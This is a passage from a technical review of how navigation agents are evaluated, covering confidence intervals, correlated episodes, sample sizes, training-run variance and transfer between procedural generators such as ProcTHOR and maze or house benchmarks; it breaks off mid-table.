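If an agent solves 80% of 64 mazes, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/64) = 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 9.8 points. With 1,000 mazes, it is 80% ± 2.5 points. Across many repeats of the test with new mazes, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate.

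This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. An agent that succeeds in all of ten episodes would get an interval of zero width, as if ten successes proved perfection. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), on automated robot training, uses the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten and 49% to 94% for eight out of ten. For 64 out of 64, its lower end is 94%. The choice of formula hardly matters for success rates in the middle of the range. For 51 successes in 64 mazes, the Wilson interval is 68% to 88% and the simple one is 70% to 90%.

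Some robotics papers instead plot a probability distribution for the success rate. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) assumes that all success rates are equally likely before any episodes are run, which gives the distribution Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) after s successes in n episodes. For 51 successes in 64 episodes, 95% of the probability lies between about 68% and 88%, so the practical difference is small. The paper states that the width of these plots reflects the limited number of episodes, not variation between tasks.

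SPL needs another method, because each episode can score anything from 0 to 1. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists several intervals that hold for any such score and any number of independent tests. The simplest, Hoeffding's, has a half-width of √(ln(40)/(2n)) at 95% confidence. On 64 mazes, that is 17 points instead of 10. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it assumes nothing about how the scores vary, and the paper's other methods can give tighter intervals.

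### Ten episodes in the same maze

If a tester ran ten episodes in each of 64 mazes and used n = 640 in the formula, the interval would shrink to ±3.1 points. This would be too narrow, as it would be with repeated episodes in Obstacle Tower's five test towers.

Let m be the number of episodes per maze and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes in the same maze. The number of independent tests to which they are equivalent is

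effective n = total episodes / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 640 episodes are worth 640/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 116 independent tests. Other correlations give:

| Correlation within a maze | Effective number of tests | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the maze makes no difference) | 640 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.1 | 337 | ±4.3 |
| 0.5 | 116 | ±7.3 |
| 1 (every episode in a maze ends the same way) | 64 | ±9.8 |

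Running more episodes in the same mazes soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.5, even a million episodes on 64 mazes would give no more information than 64/0.5 = 128 independent tests.

Scores from the same tower can be highly correlated. In the forum thread *is the evaluation seed truly random*, an entrant in the Obstacle Tower Challenge listed typical results from more than 20 evaluations on the five hidden towers. Three of them were 5, 5, 6, 6 and 10 floors; 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9; and 5, 5, 6, 5 and 10. The agent always did best in the fifth tower. In these three evaluations, the correlation within a tower is about 0.93, so the 15 episodes give about as much information as five independent ones. The entrant chose the examples to show the pattern, so the true correlation may be lower.

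A tester can get the interval right without knowing ρ by calculating the success rate in each maze, then dividing the standard deviation of the 64 rates by √64 to get the standard error.

Robotics researchers have given similar advice. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, concludes that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which simulates a factory where each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, recommends using the whole run as the unit of analysis. It also accepts statistical corrections for dependence between jobs, but warns that they can be unreliable with few runs. Such corrections can be unreliable for the same reason in a test on five towers.

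### Telling 80% from 85%

To detect a difference between two agents with true success rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

layouts per agent, with a separate set for each. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 80% and 85%, this comes to 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 900 layouts per agent. With 64 each, the test would usually miss the difference.

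Larger differences take fewer trials to detect, but still more than most robot studies run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, runs ten episodes per task and therefore reports only aggregate results. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for differences below 10 percentage points. A hundred episodes per policy is too few to compare policies on one task, since it would detect a gap between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time, but it can be enough when researchers combine results from many tasks.

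Testing both agents on the same layouts reduces the number further, because a maze that is hard for one agent is often hard for the other. Suppose the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Share of mazes |
|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 77% |
| Only the new agent succeeds | 8% |
| Only the old agent succeeds | 3% |
| Both fail | 12% |

The new agent succeeds in 85% of the mazes and the old one in 80%. Only the 11% of mazes in which their outcomes differ affect the comparison. The required number is therefore 7.85 × (0.11 − 0.05²)/0.05², or about 340 mazes, instead of 900 separate ones for each agent. With layout seeds, such a test takes no extra work to set up, but the researchers have to publish the result for each seed, because readers cannot make the paired comparison from the two averages alone.

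Two other techniques from robotics reduce the number of trials needed. The first is a sequential test, which checks the results as they come in and stops when the evidence is strong enough, with a correction for checking repeatedly. *Physical AI* describes one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. The second is a score that gives partial credit, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to such scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an example in which establishing a difference took 80 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score. Reducing the number of trials matters most when a person has to reset a real robot after each one. In a generated maze, running 900 new layouts may take less effort than designing a good partial score. An agent can also raise its partial score by getting closer to the exit without reaching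 it more often, which is a different kind of improvement from a higher success rate.

### Layouts and training runs

So far the intervals describe one trained agent. A claim that a training method is better also has to allow for the luck of each training run. Suppose agents trained by the same method differ in true success rate with a standard deviation of 6 points. If every agent takes the same test, the two sources of error combine roughly as follows:

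| Training runs | Test mazes | Error from runs | Error from mazes | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Adding seven training runs reduces it by more than a third, but using ten times as many mazes barely reduces it.

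With three runs, the uncertainty is greater than the table suggests, because researchers have to estimate the 6-point standard deviation from only three values, and that estimate is very rough. The standard correction replaces the 1.96 in the confidence interval with 4.3, which makes the interval from the runs alone ±15 points. With ten runs, the multiplier is 2.26 and the interval is ±4.3 points.

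Large benchmarks still neglect variation between training runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises The Colosseum, a robotics benchmark with hundreds of test sets, for training each baseline from a single seed and reporting no uncertainty intervals.

### What a few training runs can conceal

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading results from a small number of runs can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those runs to imitate studies with as few as three. They found that it took 50 to 100 runs to get a good estimate of the median score across games, which was the usual summary at the time. Most published studies had three or five runs.

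Differences in testing procedure could also reverse a ranking. The published score for the CURL algorithm was the highest of ten evaluations during training, and it exceeded the score of an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far above CURL's. The 23.6-floor record in Obstacle Tower has a similar bias.

They recommend using a stratified bootstrap to report an interval for the overall score. For a method with ten runs on each task, a program draws ten runs at random from each task's ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. On the Atari games, ten runs per task gave reliable intervals, but three runs gave intervals that were too narrow.

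*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the interquartile mean for the overall score, rather than the mean or the median. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. On Atari, a single IMPALA agent trained on 57 games had a median human-normalised score of 59.7% and a mean of 176.9%, because a few games produced huge scores. The interquartile mean ignores such outliers but uses more of the data than the median does, so it needs fewer runs. Its weakness for navigation tests is that the discarded lowest quarter contains the most serious failures.

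Another measure, the optimality gap, is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. If the target is the human score, the gap equals 100% minus the capped mean. IMPALA's capped mean of 49.4% on DMLab-30 therefore corresponds to a gap of 50.6 points. Like the capped mean, the gap doesn't reflect differences between scores above human level.

A performance profile keeps more of the detail. For every threshold τ, it gives the share of scores above τ. Applied to the DMLab-30 results for the single IMPALA agent and the 30 specialists, it looks like this:

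| Human-normalised score above | Single agent | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 of 30 tasks | 25 of 30 |
| 50% | 16 | 14 |
| 75% | 7 | 8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

The single agent leads at most thresholds, but the specialists are slightly ahead at 75%. When profiles cross like this, the ranking can depend on the choice of summary. These numbers come from one agent per task, so they don't show how much another round of training would change them.

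Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined Procgen, the 2D suite with generated levels, using ten runs per game for each of six methods. They estimated the probability that a run of one method would beat a run of another on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC, which automatically selects ways of altering the training images, had been reported to outperform PLR, which selects the training levels to replay. The probability that it beat PLR was only 40–50%, so the data did not support ranking it higher. For several other published improvements, the probability was 50–70%, where 50% means that neither method is more likely to win. This measure ignores the size of the improvement, so a method that was reliably better by a trivial amount would score close to 100%.

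The standard form of Agarwal and colleagues' bootstrap treats the tasks as fixed. For a method tested on one VizDoom task, one DeepMind Lab task and Obstacle Tower, the interval would therefore cover new training runs on those three tasks, but not performance on a fourth. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the tasks, the intervals became much wider. Resampling only three tasks would be close to meaningless, so results on these platforms cannot support a claim about navigation in general, however many runs researchers add.

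### What a comparable report has to state

Another group can compare its agent with a published one only if it can reproduce the test and knows how uncertain the score is. The entries below, invented for a VizDoom maze test, would be enough for that:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and success rule | reach the exit within 2,100 steps; one attempt per maze |
| Test layouts | 1,000 mazes of 13×13 cells, with generator version, settings and seeds; none used for training or tuning |
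| Agent's inputs and controls | camera image only; eight actions; one decision every four frames |
| Training | 10 runs of 200 million steps on 10,000 mazes; final version of each agent tested |
| Choice of actions in the test | drawn from the policy's probabilities |
| Scores | 84% on training mazes, 80% on held-out mazes |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 75–85% for the held-out score, covering both runs and mazes |
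| References | random play 31%; five people with an hour's practice, 20 mazes each, 96% |

The inputs and controls entry includes timing because changing how often an agent acts or how many past observations it receives changes the system under test, as *Physical AI* notes. The human entry includes the amount of practice so that readers can judge whether the 96% reference is hard to match.

A file with the outcome, path length and final position for every run and seed would be even more useful. Other researchers could then apply a different success threshold, calculate SPL or compare their own agent maze by maze without retraining the original agent.

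## Generated houses and tests on houses from another source, 2022–2026

A household robot has to find things in homes, which have kitchens, doors and furniture that mazes lack. Before 2022, virtual homes came mainly from 3D scans of real buildings or from artists who modelled rooms by hand, and both methods take hours of human work for each new layout. In 2022 a group at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released a generator of furnished houses and tested its agents in houses that the generator had not made.

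### Scanned buildings

*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian et al., 2019) introduced the simulator of that name and used two collections of scanned buildings, Gibson and Matterport3D. Many scans have holes in the floor or smeared surfaces, and only 106 of Gibson's 572 were good enough to keep. The Gibson test set has 1,000 episodes but only 10 buildings, so its scores depend heavily on which buildings were chosen.

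The agent had to walk to given coordinates, and it always knew its exact position and heading. With no camera at all, it still reached the goal in 62% of the Gibson test episodes, apparently by following walls. Savva and colleagues then trained agents on one collection and tested them on the other. The table gives their SPL:

| Agent's sensors | Trained on | Tested on Gibson | Tested on Matterport3D |
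|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Gibson | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Depth | Matterport3D | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Colour and depth | Gibson | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Colour and depth | Matterport3D | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The colour-and-depth agent trained on Gibson scored 0.17 lower on Matterport3D than on Gibson, but the agent trained on Matterport3D did even worse on Matterport3D. Savva and colleagues think that Gibson's shorter routes, which average 7 metres against 11.5 in Matterport3D, let agents reach the goal by chance more often early in training and so learn faster. A drop between sources can therefore come from harder test buildings, not only from unfamiliar ones. An agent trained on the target buildings is a useful reference only if it has had enough training.

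### How ProcTHOR builds a house

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator that extends AI2-THOR, a simulator in which agents can move objects, open them or switch them on. Each house starts from one of 16 room specifications, which are trees that list the rooms and group those that should connect. One specification pairs a bedroom with a bathroom, and a kitchen with a living room. Weights set the rooms' relative sizes, so a weight of 3 for the bedroom and 2 for the bathroom would give the bedroom about 60% of their combined area.

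The appendix to *ProcTHOR* gives the remaining steps:

1. **Outline.** For a house with n rooms, the generator usually draws a length and a width close to 3√n metres, which is 6 metres for four rooms. It then cuts small rectangles out of the corners, two or three of them in a typical four-room house.
2. **Rooms.** It divides the outline into a bedroom-and-bathroom zone and a kitchen-and-living-room zone, and divides each zone again. Then it enlarges the whole plan by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2, to give the agent space to move.
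3. **Doors.** Most connected rooms get a door. Between a kitchen and a living room, there is a 37.5% chance of no wall at all, a 37.5% chance of an empty door frame and a 25% chance of a door.
4. **Finishes.** It picks wall, floor and ceiling materials, a ceiling height and a time of day.
5. **Furniture.** It splits the free floor of each room into rectangles, usually takes the largest, and picks an object that fits there and suits the room. A fridge can stand in a corner or along a wall, with its back to the wall, but never in a bathroom. The generator subtracts the space the object takes up and repeats, seven times in most rooms. Some choices are groups, such as a dining table with its chairs.
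6. **Smaller objects.** It hangs windows, paintings and televisions, then puts small objects on the furniture. To decide how often a plate should appear on a counter, the designers counted objects in two existing sets of hand-made rooms, AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR.

Finally, a program checks that an agent could walk into every room without moving anything. The program starts from a point inside the house and explores a grid of points 25 centimetres apart. If any room has fewer than five reachable points, the generator discards the house and builds another from the same specification. This keeps rejections from changing the mix of specifications.

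The designers expected sensible object placement to make training more efficient, because an agent would have to search much longer if a toilet could be in any room. With sensible placement, an agent can learn that toilets are in bathrooms. Unlike the coin's position at the end of every CoinRun level, this pattern also holds in real homes.

A workstation with four graphics cards generated the 10,000 training houses in an hour. There are also 1,000 validation houses and 1,000 test houses. The library contains 1,633 object models of 108 types. For types with more than five models, about two thirds of the models appear only in training houses, and the rest are split between validation and test houses. Types with five or fewer models use the same models in all three sets. An agent in a test house will see unfamiliar chairs, but some other objects may be exact copies of ones it saw in training.

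### ArchitecTHOR: ten houses for testing only

Deitke and colleagues also wanted to test their agents on realistic floor plans. AI2-iTHOR consists of single rooms, and RoboTHOR of dormitory-sized mazes of wall panels, so they had professional artists build ArchitecTHOR, a set of five validation and five test houses. This took about 320 hours of work. The validation houses have four to eight rooms and contain 121 objects on average, compared with 76 in a generated house.

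The task was to find an object of a named type using only a colour camera. A network trained on AI2-iTHOR succeeded in 18.5% of the ArchitecTHOR episodes. A network of the same general design, trained on the generated houses, succeeded in 31.4%, and SPL rose from 0.118 to 0.195.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating houses by algorithm. The first network had trained in single rooms, so it had never needed to leave a room to find something. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on many hand-made houses, but at 32 hours per house, artists would need 320,000 hours to make 10,000 of them. The result does show that a large set of generated houses prepared a network better than a small set of carefully made rooms.

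With only five test houses, the scores also depend a lot on chance, as they did with five towers in Obstacle Tower. But both networks were tested in the same houses, so the 13-point difference between them is more reliable than either score.

### From 10 houses to 10,000

Deitke and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses to measure how the number of houses affects performance. They stopped training each agent when its training success reached 80%, so only the test scores differed between agents. HM3D, in the fourth column, is a collection of 1,000 scanned buildings.

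| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D | AI2-iTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 28.7% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 10.4% | 42.0% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 4.7% | 53.0% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 64.9% |

On RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, every tenfold increase in training houses added between 11 and 13 points, with no sign of levelling off at 10,000. On its project page, the Allen Institute for AI writes that adding houses "consistently improves" performance without further training. This overstates the results on the scanned buildings, where the agent trained on 100 houses did slightly better than the one trained on 10,000. On ArchitecTHOR, success dipped by 1.4 points between 100 and 1,000 houses while SPL kept rising, but that dip is too small to be meaningful with only five test houses.

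The drop from 80% in training to 27.0% on ArchitecTHOR combines the effects of new layouts, a new source and any difference in difficulty, so it isn't a generalisation gap in the sense used for mazes. Results on the 1,000 generated test houses would have separated the effect of new layouts from the other two, but the table doesn't include them.

(The 27.0% is lower than the 31.4% in the main result partly, perhaps, because this experiment left out the random changes to objects' materials that the main training used.)

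### Success without further training

The agents in the main experiment also took tests that other groups had designed, first with no training on those benchmarks (a "zero-shot" test) and then after some:

| Object search in | Comparison system | ProcTHOR only | ProcTHOR, then the benchmark's own training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR | 68.4% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| RoboTHOR | 47.0% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
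| HM3D scans | 54.0% | 9.0% | 53.0% |
| HM3D scans, larger network | 54.0% | 13.2% | 54.4% |

In the first two rows, the agent that had never seen the benchmark's scenes beat the comparison system, which had trained on them. It also won in a task where a robot arm carries an object to a target position (37.9% against 29.2%), but it did worse at putting a room back in order (3.8% against 7.1%).

On scanned buildings, the agent mostly failed until it had trained on scans. Scans look different from computer-drawn rooms, and many of the scanned buildings have several floors, while every ProcTHOR house has one. The published comparison doesn't include the same network trained on scans alone, so it is unclear how much the generated houses contributed to the final success rate of 54.4%.

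### What a different source adds

ProcTHOR's walls always meet at right angles, and its furniture always stands parallel to them. Relying on either fact would not hurt an agent in other ProcTHOR houses, however many the tester tried. Artists and architects don't have to follow these rules, so success in their houses rules out some explanations that a test on the same generator leaves open. Testing a robot policy on several maze generators has the same benefit.

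A test on houses from another source can rule out more when that source is more independent of the training houses. Most of the objects in ArchitecTHOR come from ProcTHOR's library, though its houses follow the same division into training, validation and test models. AI2-iTHOR is closer still to ProcTHOR, since it shares much of the object library and helped to set the frequencies for small objects. The zero-shot results fall in the order that would be expected if shared material helped: 75.7% on AI2-iTHOR, 55.0% on RoboTHOR, 31.4% on ArchitecTHOR and about 10% on scans. But the buildings also get larger in roughly that order, from single rooms to multi-storey houses, so size could explain much of the decline. Separating the two effects would require furnishing the ArchitecTHOR houses with objects from an unrelated library and testing the same agents again.

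Tests in artist-designed or scanned houses don't cover everything a robot would meet in an occupied home. An artist-designed house can have a plausible floor plan but lack motion blur, glare and clutter. Scans look like real buildings, but nothing in them moves.

Public test houses also give less reliable scores the more they are used. Any group can download the ArchitecTHOR houses for free, test many versions of an agent on them and publish the best result. This inflates the score, as it did for the 23.6-floor record in Obstacle Tower. A generator can replace an overused test set with new houses, but artists would need about 160 hours to replace the five ArchitecTHOR test houses.

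### Scans and synthetic scenes in OmniNavBench

*Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniNavBench, built from 85 synthetic scenes and 85 Matterport3D scans. Of these, 112 are for training and 58 for testing. Each instruction gives at least two tasks in sequence, such as following a person and then finding a bin. The agent controls a simulated wheeled, four-legged or humanoid robot, and the simulator models friction, momentum and falls.

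Four existing navigation models were run on the test without being trained on it. The highest success rate was 8.74%, by OmniNav on the four-legged robot, and most other combinations of model and robot stayed below 2%. Uni-NaVid, which uses a language model to turn camera video and a written instruction into actions, reached the goal area at some point in 26.5% of episodes on the same robot, but stopped there in only 2.0%.

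OmniNav's success rate also depended on the wording of the instructions, rising from 8.74% to 14.47% when Sun and colleagues rewrote them in the first person. The buildings and tasks had not changed, so part of the low score reflects how the model handles language.

Sun and colleagues report that every combination of model and robot failed more often in the scans than in the synthetic scenes, and they attribute this to the scans' irregular shapes, dense clutter and narrow passages. A higher failure rate in the scans is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. One of the four models, MTU3D, never succeeded on any robot, so its failure rate must have been 100% in both kinds of scene. The best score, 8.74%, is consistent with nine successes in 103 episodes, which leaves very few successes to compare between the two kinds of scene.

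The true difference could be larger, because some models may have already trained on the scanned buildings. Many navigation models train on Room-to-Room, which also takes its scenes from Matterport3D. OmniNavBench keeps its own training and test scenes apart, but this doesn't prevent overlap with a model's other training data. Any such overlap should have helped the models in the scans.

### From indoors to outdoors in NavVerse

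*NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts homes and offices inside simulated cities. The benchmark has 100 indoor scenes, 50 outdoor scenes and 50 in which the agent starts indoors and has to find its way out. No scene appears in both the training and evaluation sets. The evaluation sets contain 10 indoor scenes and 10 cities.

Uni-NaVid had the best success rates, again without training on the benchmark. ("Place search" means finding a restaurant, a bank or a similar destination.)

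| Task | Indoors | Outdoors | Indoors to outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object search | 17.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Place search | – | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| Following directions | 10.7% | 14.0% | 7.3% |

Place search succeeded in 12 of 68 episodes that began outdoors and 2 of 55 that began indoors. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large, although episodes in the same city are not fully independent. In 38% of the place searches that began indoors, Uni-NaVid never left the building, a weakness that a benchmark of houses alone would not reveal.

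PoliFormer, a policy trained indoors by reinforcement learning, found 12.7% of objects indoors and none in the other two settings. Nearly all its outdoor failures were timeouts.

A separate experiment in *NavVerse* shows how much a success rate can depend on the robot's body. Wu and colleagues gave two simulated robots a correct path to follow, so neither had to search. The four-legged robot completed every path, while the wheeled one completed 47.5% on a surface with normal grip and 30.8% on a slippery one. In a simulator that ignores such physics, the two robots would have scored the same.

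These results are for specialised navigation models. Neither benchmark paper tested a general-purpose model from late 2026, such as GPT-6-Astra, which Dai and colleagues used, so the low scores do not show how well the strongest current models could do on the same tasks.

### Simulated and real success

Wang and colleagues report that the best systems now succeed in more than 85% of simulated episodes in unseen buildings on the original Room-to-Room task. To see how simulated success carries over to a physical robot, they ran two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places it had no prior information about, including laboratories, cafés, libraries, homes and a garden. Each system attempted the same 100 tasks, ten per place.

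CLASH takes a full panorama as input and selects a point to move to, and a conventional program then steers there using a laser scanner and a map. JanusVLN uses one forward-facing camera and selects each small movement itself.

| Measure | CLASH | JanusVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 66% | 61% |
| Success on the real robot | 51% | 22% |
| Came within range of the goal at any point | 67% | 27% |
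| Stopped in the place the instruction described | 37% | 17% |
| Episodes with a collision | 7% | 51% |

The two systems were 5 points apart in simulation and 29 in reality. Wang and colleagues caution that the systems differ in sensors, mapping and control as well as model design, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

The real tasks were also harder than the simulated ones. Of the 100 tasks, 70 had ordinary step-by-step directions, 20 described an intention, such as being tired and wanting a bed, and 10 required the robot to turn back. CLASH succeeded in 7 of the intention tasks (35%) and in none that involved turning back. Its other 44 successes must have come from the 70 ordinary tasks, a rate of 63%. Its 66% rate in simulation is within the 95% interval for that figure, 51% to 73%, so its performance on ordinary tasks may not have dropped at all. By the same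 arithmetic, JanusVLN succeeded in 15 of the 70 ordinary tasks, or 21%, so its fall from 61% in simulation can't be due to the unusual instructions.

Collisions probably account for much of it. Some simulators let an agent slide along an obstacle, whereas Wang and colleagues ended the episode at the first collision. Assuming every collision counted as a failure, JanusVLN succeeded in 22 of its 49 collision-free episodes (45%) and CLASH in 51 of 93 (55%). These rates suggest that JanusVLN's simulated score didn't measure its ability to avoid collisions, which the real robot needed in about half of the tasks. They don't predict how JanusVLN would do with a laser scanner, because the collision-free episodes may have been the easier ones.

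The stricter measure in the table counts a stop as successful only if a person judges that the robot is where the instruction said. The usual measure accepts any stop within 3 metres of the goal, so a robot told to stop outside a door can succeed by stopping just inside it. CLASH loses 14 of its 51 successes under the stricter measure. Simulated tests seldom check whether the robot's position matches the instruction, because a match is hard to define for a program.

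Wang and colleagues found no clear advantage in the residential scenes, although the simulators used to train such systems contain mostly homes. They ran ten tasks per place, which is enough to detect only a very large advantage.

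## How far a result depends on the generator, 2018–2026

Agents trained on ProcTHOR's generated houses did well in some buildings from other sources and badly in others. Studies that compare several generators, or compare generated levels with human-made ones, help explain why. More recent work uses AI systems to build layouts, which makes it harder to know whether a layout can be solved.

### Generated levels and human-designed ones

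In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of four 2D arcade games and tested them on five human-designed levels per game. Each generator had a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. Others started at 0, and the setting rose by 0.01 after every win and fell by 0.01 after every loss.

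The table shows the better of the two methods in each game, with scores as a share of the maximum possible points:

| Game | Training difficulty | Hardest generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox (collect gems under fire) | fixed at 1 | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda (find a key and leave a maze) | rising | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash (collect gems in a cave) | fixed at 1 | 28% | 14% |
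| Frogs (cross roads and rivers) | rising | 57% | 0% |

Frogs gives one point for a win and nothing otherwise, so average scores are win rates. Its agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, the agent did equally well on generated and human-designed levels, though that result comes from a single training run.

Justesen and colleagues compared human-designed levels with generated ones by reducing each level to two numbers and plotting the human-designed levels beside 1,000 generated levels per game. One human-designed Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lay close to a small group of generated levels, but the agents failed on all five. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels lay far from any generated level, yet the agents still kept about half of their score. Closeness to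 generated levels on such a plot is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will perform.

Training on a few levels from the same source as the test levels can work better than training on an unlimited supply from a different source. Zelda agents trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 points on the fifth, while agents trained for equally long on generated levels of rising difficulty scored 0.96. On the hardest generated levels, the agents trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37 and those trained on generated levels scored 4.28. The first comparison uses only one test level.

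Changing a generator's settings can matter as much as changing the generator. After 60 million steps, Zelda agents trained only at difficulty 1 scored 3.56 at that difficulty but 0.27 at difficulty 0.5, slightly less than random play. The weakness was temporary, since they scored 3.05 at difficulty 0.5 after 100 million steps, but testing only at difficulty 1 would not have revealed it.

### Four generators, five policies

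Jestel and colleagues compared generators more systematically, in 2D navigation by laser scanner. Their simulated robot has no camera and no map. It receives 1,200 distance readings, its speed, and the direction and distance of the goal, and it has about 51 seconds to get there. They used four generators:

- **Sparse** scatters obstacles of random shapes and sizes over an open space.
- **Maze** builds a loop-free maze with Prim's algorithm and then removes some of the walls.
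- **Graph** joins random points with corridors that meet at irregular angles.
- **Wave Function Collapse** fits tiles together under rules about which may be neighbours, to make warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and obstacle fields.

Four policies each trained on one generator, and a fifth trained on all four for the same total number of steps. Each policy had three training runs, and every run faced the same 1,000 maps per generator. These are the average success rates:

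| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Wave Function Collapse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Graph | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Wave Function Collapse | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The sparse policy had the highest success rate on its own generator but the lowest average on the other three, at 34.5%. The Wave Function Collapse policy scored 6 points lower on its own generator but averaged 83.7% on the other three. Testing each policy only on its own generator would therefore have favored the sparse policy, which transfers far worse.

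The combined policy matched or nearly matched each specialist on maps from that specialist's generator, although only about a quarter of its training used that generator. However, its 91.5% is an average over four generators that were all used in its training. To estimate performance on maps from a new generator, the researchers could have trained on three generators and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each of the four.

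### Why mazes prepare a robot for open space, but not the reverse

Jestel and colleagues recorded how each episode ended, which explains much of the asymmetry:

| Policy and test | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse policy on mazes | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Maze policy on sparse maps | 84.6% | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| Maze policy on mazes | 75.1% | 2.8% | 22.1% |
| Maze policy on Wave Function Collapse maps | 41.9% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
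| Combined policy on mazes | 76.7% | 4.2% | 19.1% |

The sparse policy drove straight at the goal. This works in open space as long as the robot swerves around the occasional obstacle, but in a maze a wall is nearly always in the way. The maze policy had learned to keep clear of walls, which also helps in open space. But its speed suited corridors, and with no walls near the goal it tended to overshoot and circle until time ran out.

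Training on harder maps does not always transfer to easier ones. The maze policy did worse than the sparse policy on the Wave Function Collapse maps, 41.9% against 50.5%, even though all the other policies had their lowest success rates on mazes. Transfer depends on whether the training maps require the skills needed on the test maps, and a mixture of open areas and corridors requires more of those skills.

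### Planner hints and a real robot

In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained policies on all four generators and gave some of them hints from a path planner. The hints were the directions of the next five half-metre stretches of a planned path. They also tried adding a memory to the network:

| Policy | Mazes | Average of four generators |
|---|---|---|
| No hints, no memory | 70.3% | 90.2% |
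| Memory | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| Hints | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Hints and memory | 97.0% | 98.3% |

Hints almost eliminated the difference between mazes and other maps. Without hints, memory helped the robot, mostly in mazes, where it has to avoid returning to the same dead end. The planner needs a map, so the 98.8% measures how well the robot follows a route rather than whether it can find one, as with the map-reading agents in DeepMind Lab.

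A simple controller that followed the planned path at 1 metre per second, without any learning, succeeded on 96.8% of the mazes. At 2 metres per second it succeeded on only 0.8%, because it could not slow down for corners. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 metres per second and reached the goal in about half the slower controller's time.

The researchers then put several policies on a real wheeled robot without retraining them. In an arena cluttered with tables, traffic cones and footballs, the robot reached its goal with the combined policy. In a maze-like layout, it hit the dividing wall with the sparse policy, and with the combined policy it drove into the same dead end twice and failed. With the policy that had memory, it entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then drove to the goal. These runs agree with the simulated failures but are too few to give success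 rates.

### Cities written by a coding agent

All these generators follow rules that people wrote, whereas *SimWorld Studio* (Kang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the code that builds each environment. The model works from a description, such as a residential street with a park, and places buildings, roads and trees in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. Programs check for overlapping or floating objects, and a second model compares screenshots with the description. The coding model then corrects its mistakes and saves the procedures that worked for later use.

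The navigating agents were language models of three sizes from the Qwen3.5 family. Their networks did not change during training. Instead, the system turned their experience in 1,200 training episodes into written advice and added it to their instructions. The test used 329 held-out episodes on new maps from the same system:

| Model | Reach a point: before | After | Find an object: before | After |
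|---|---|---|---|---|
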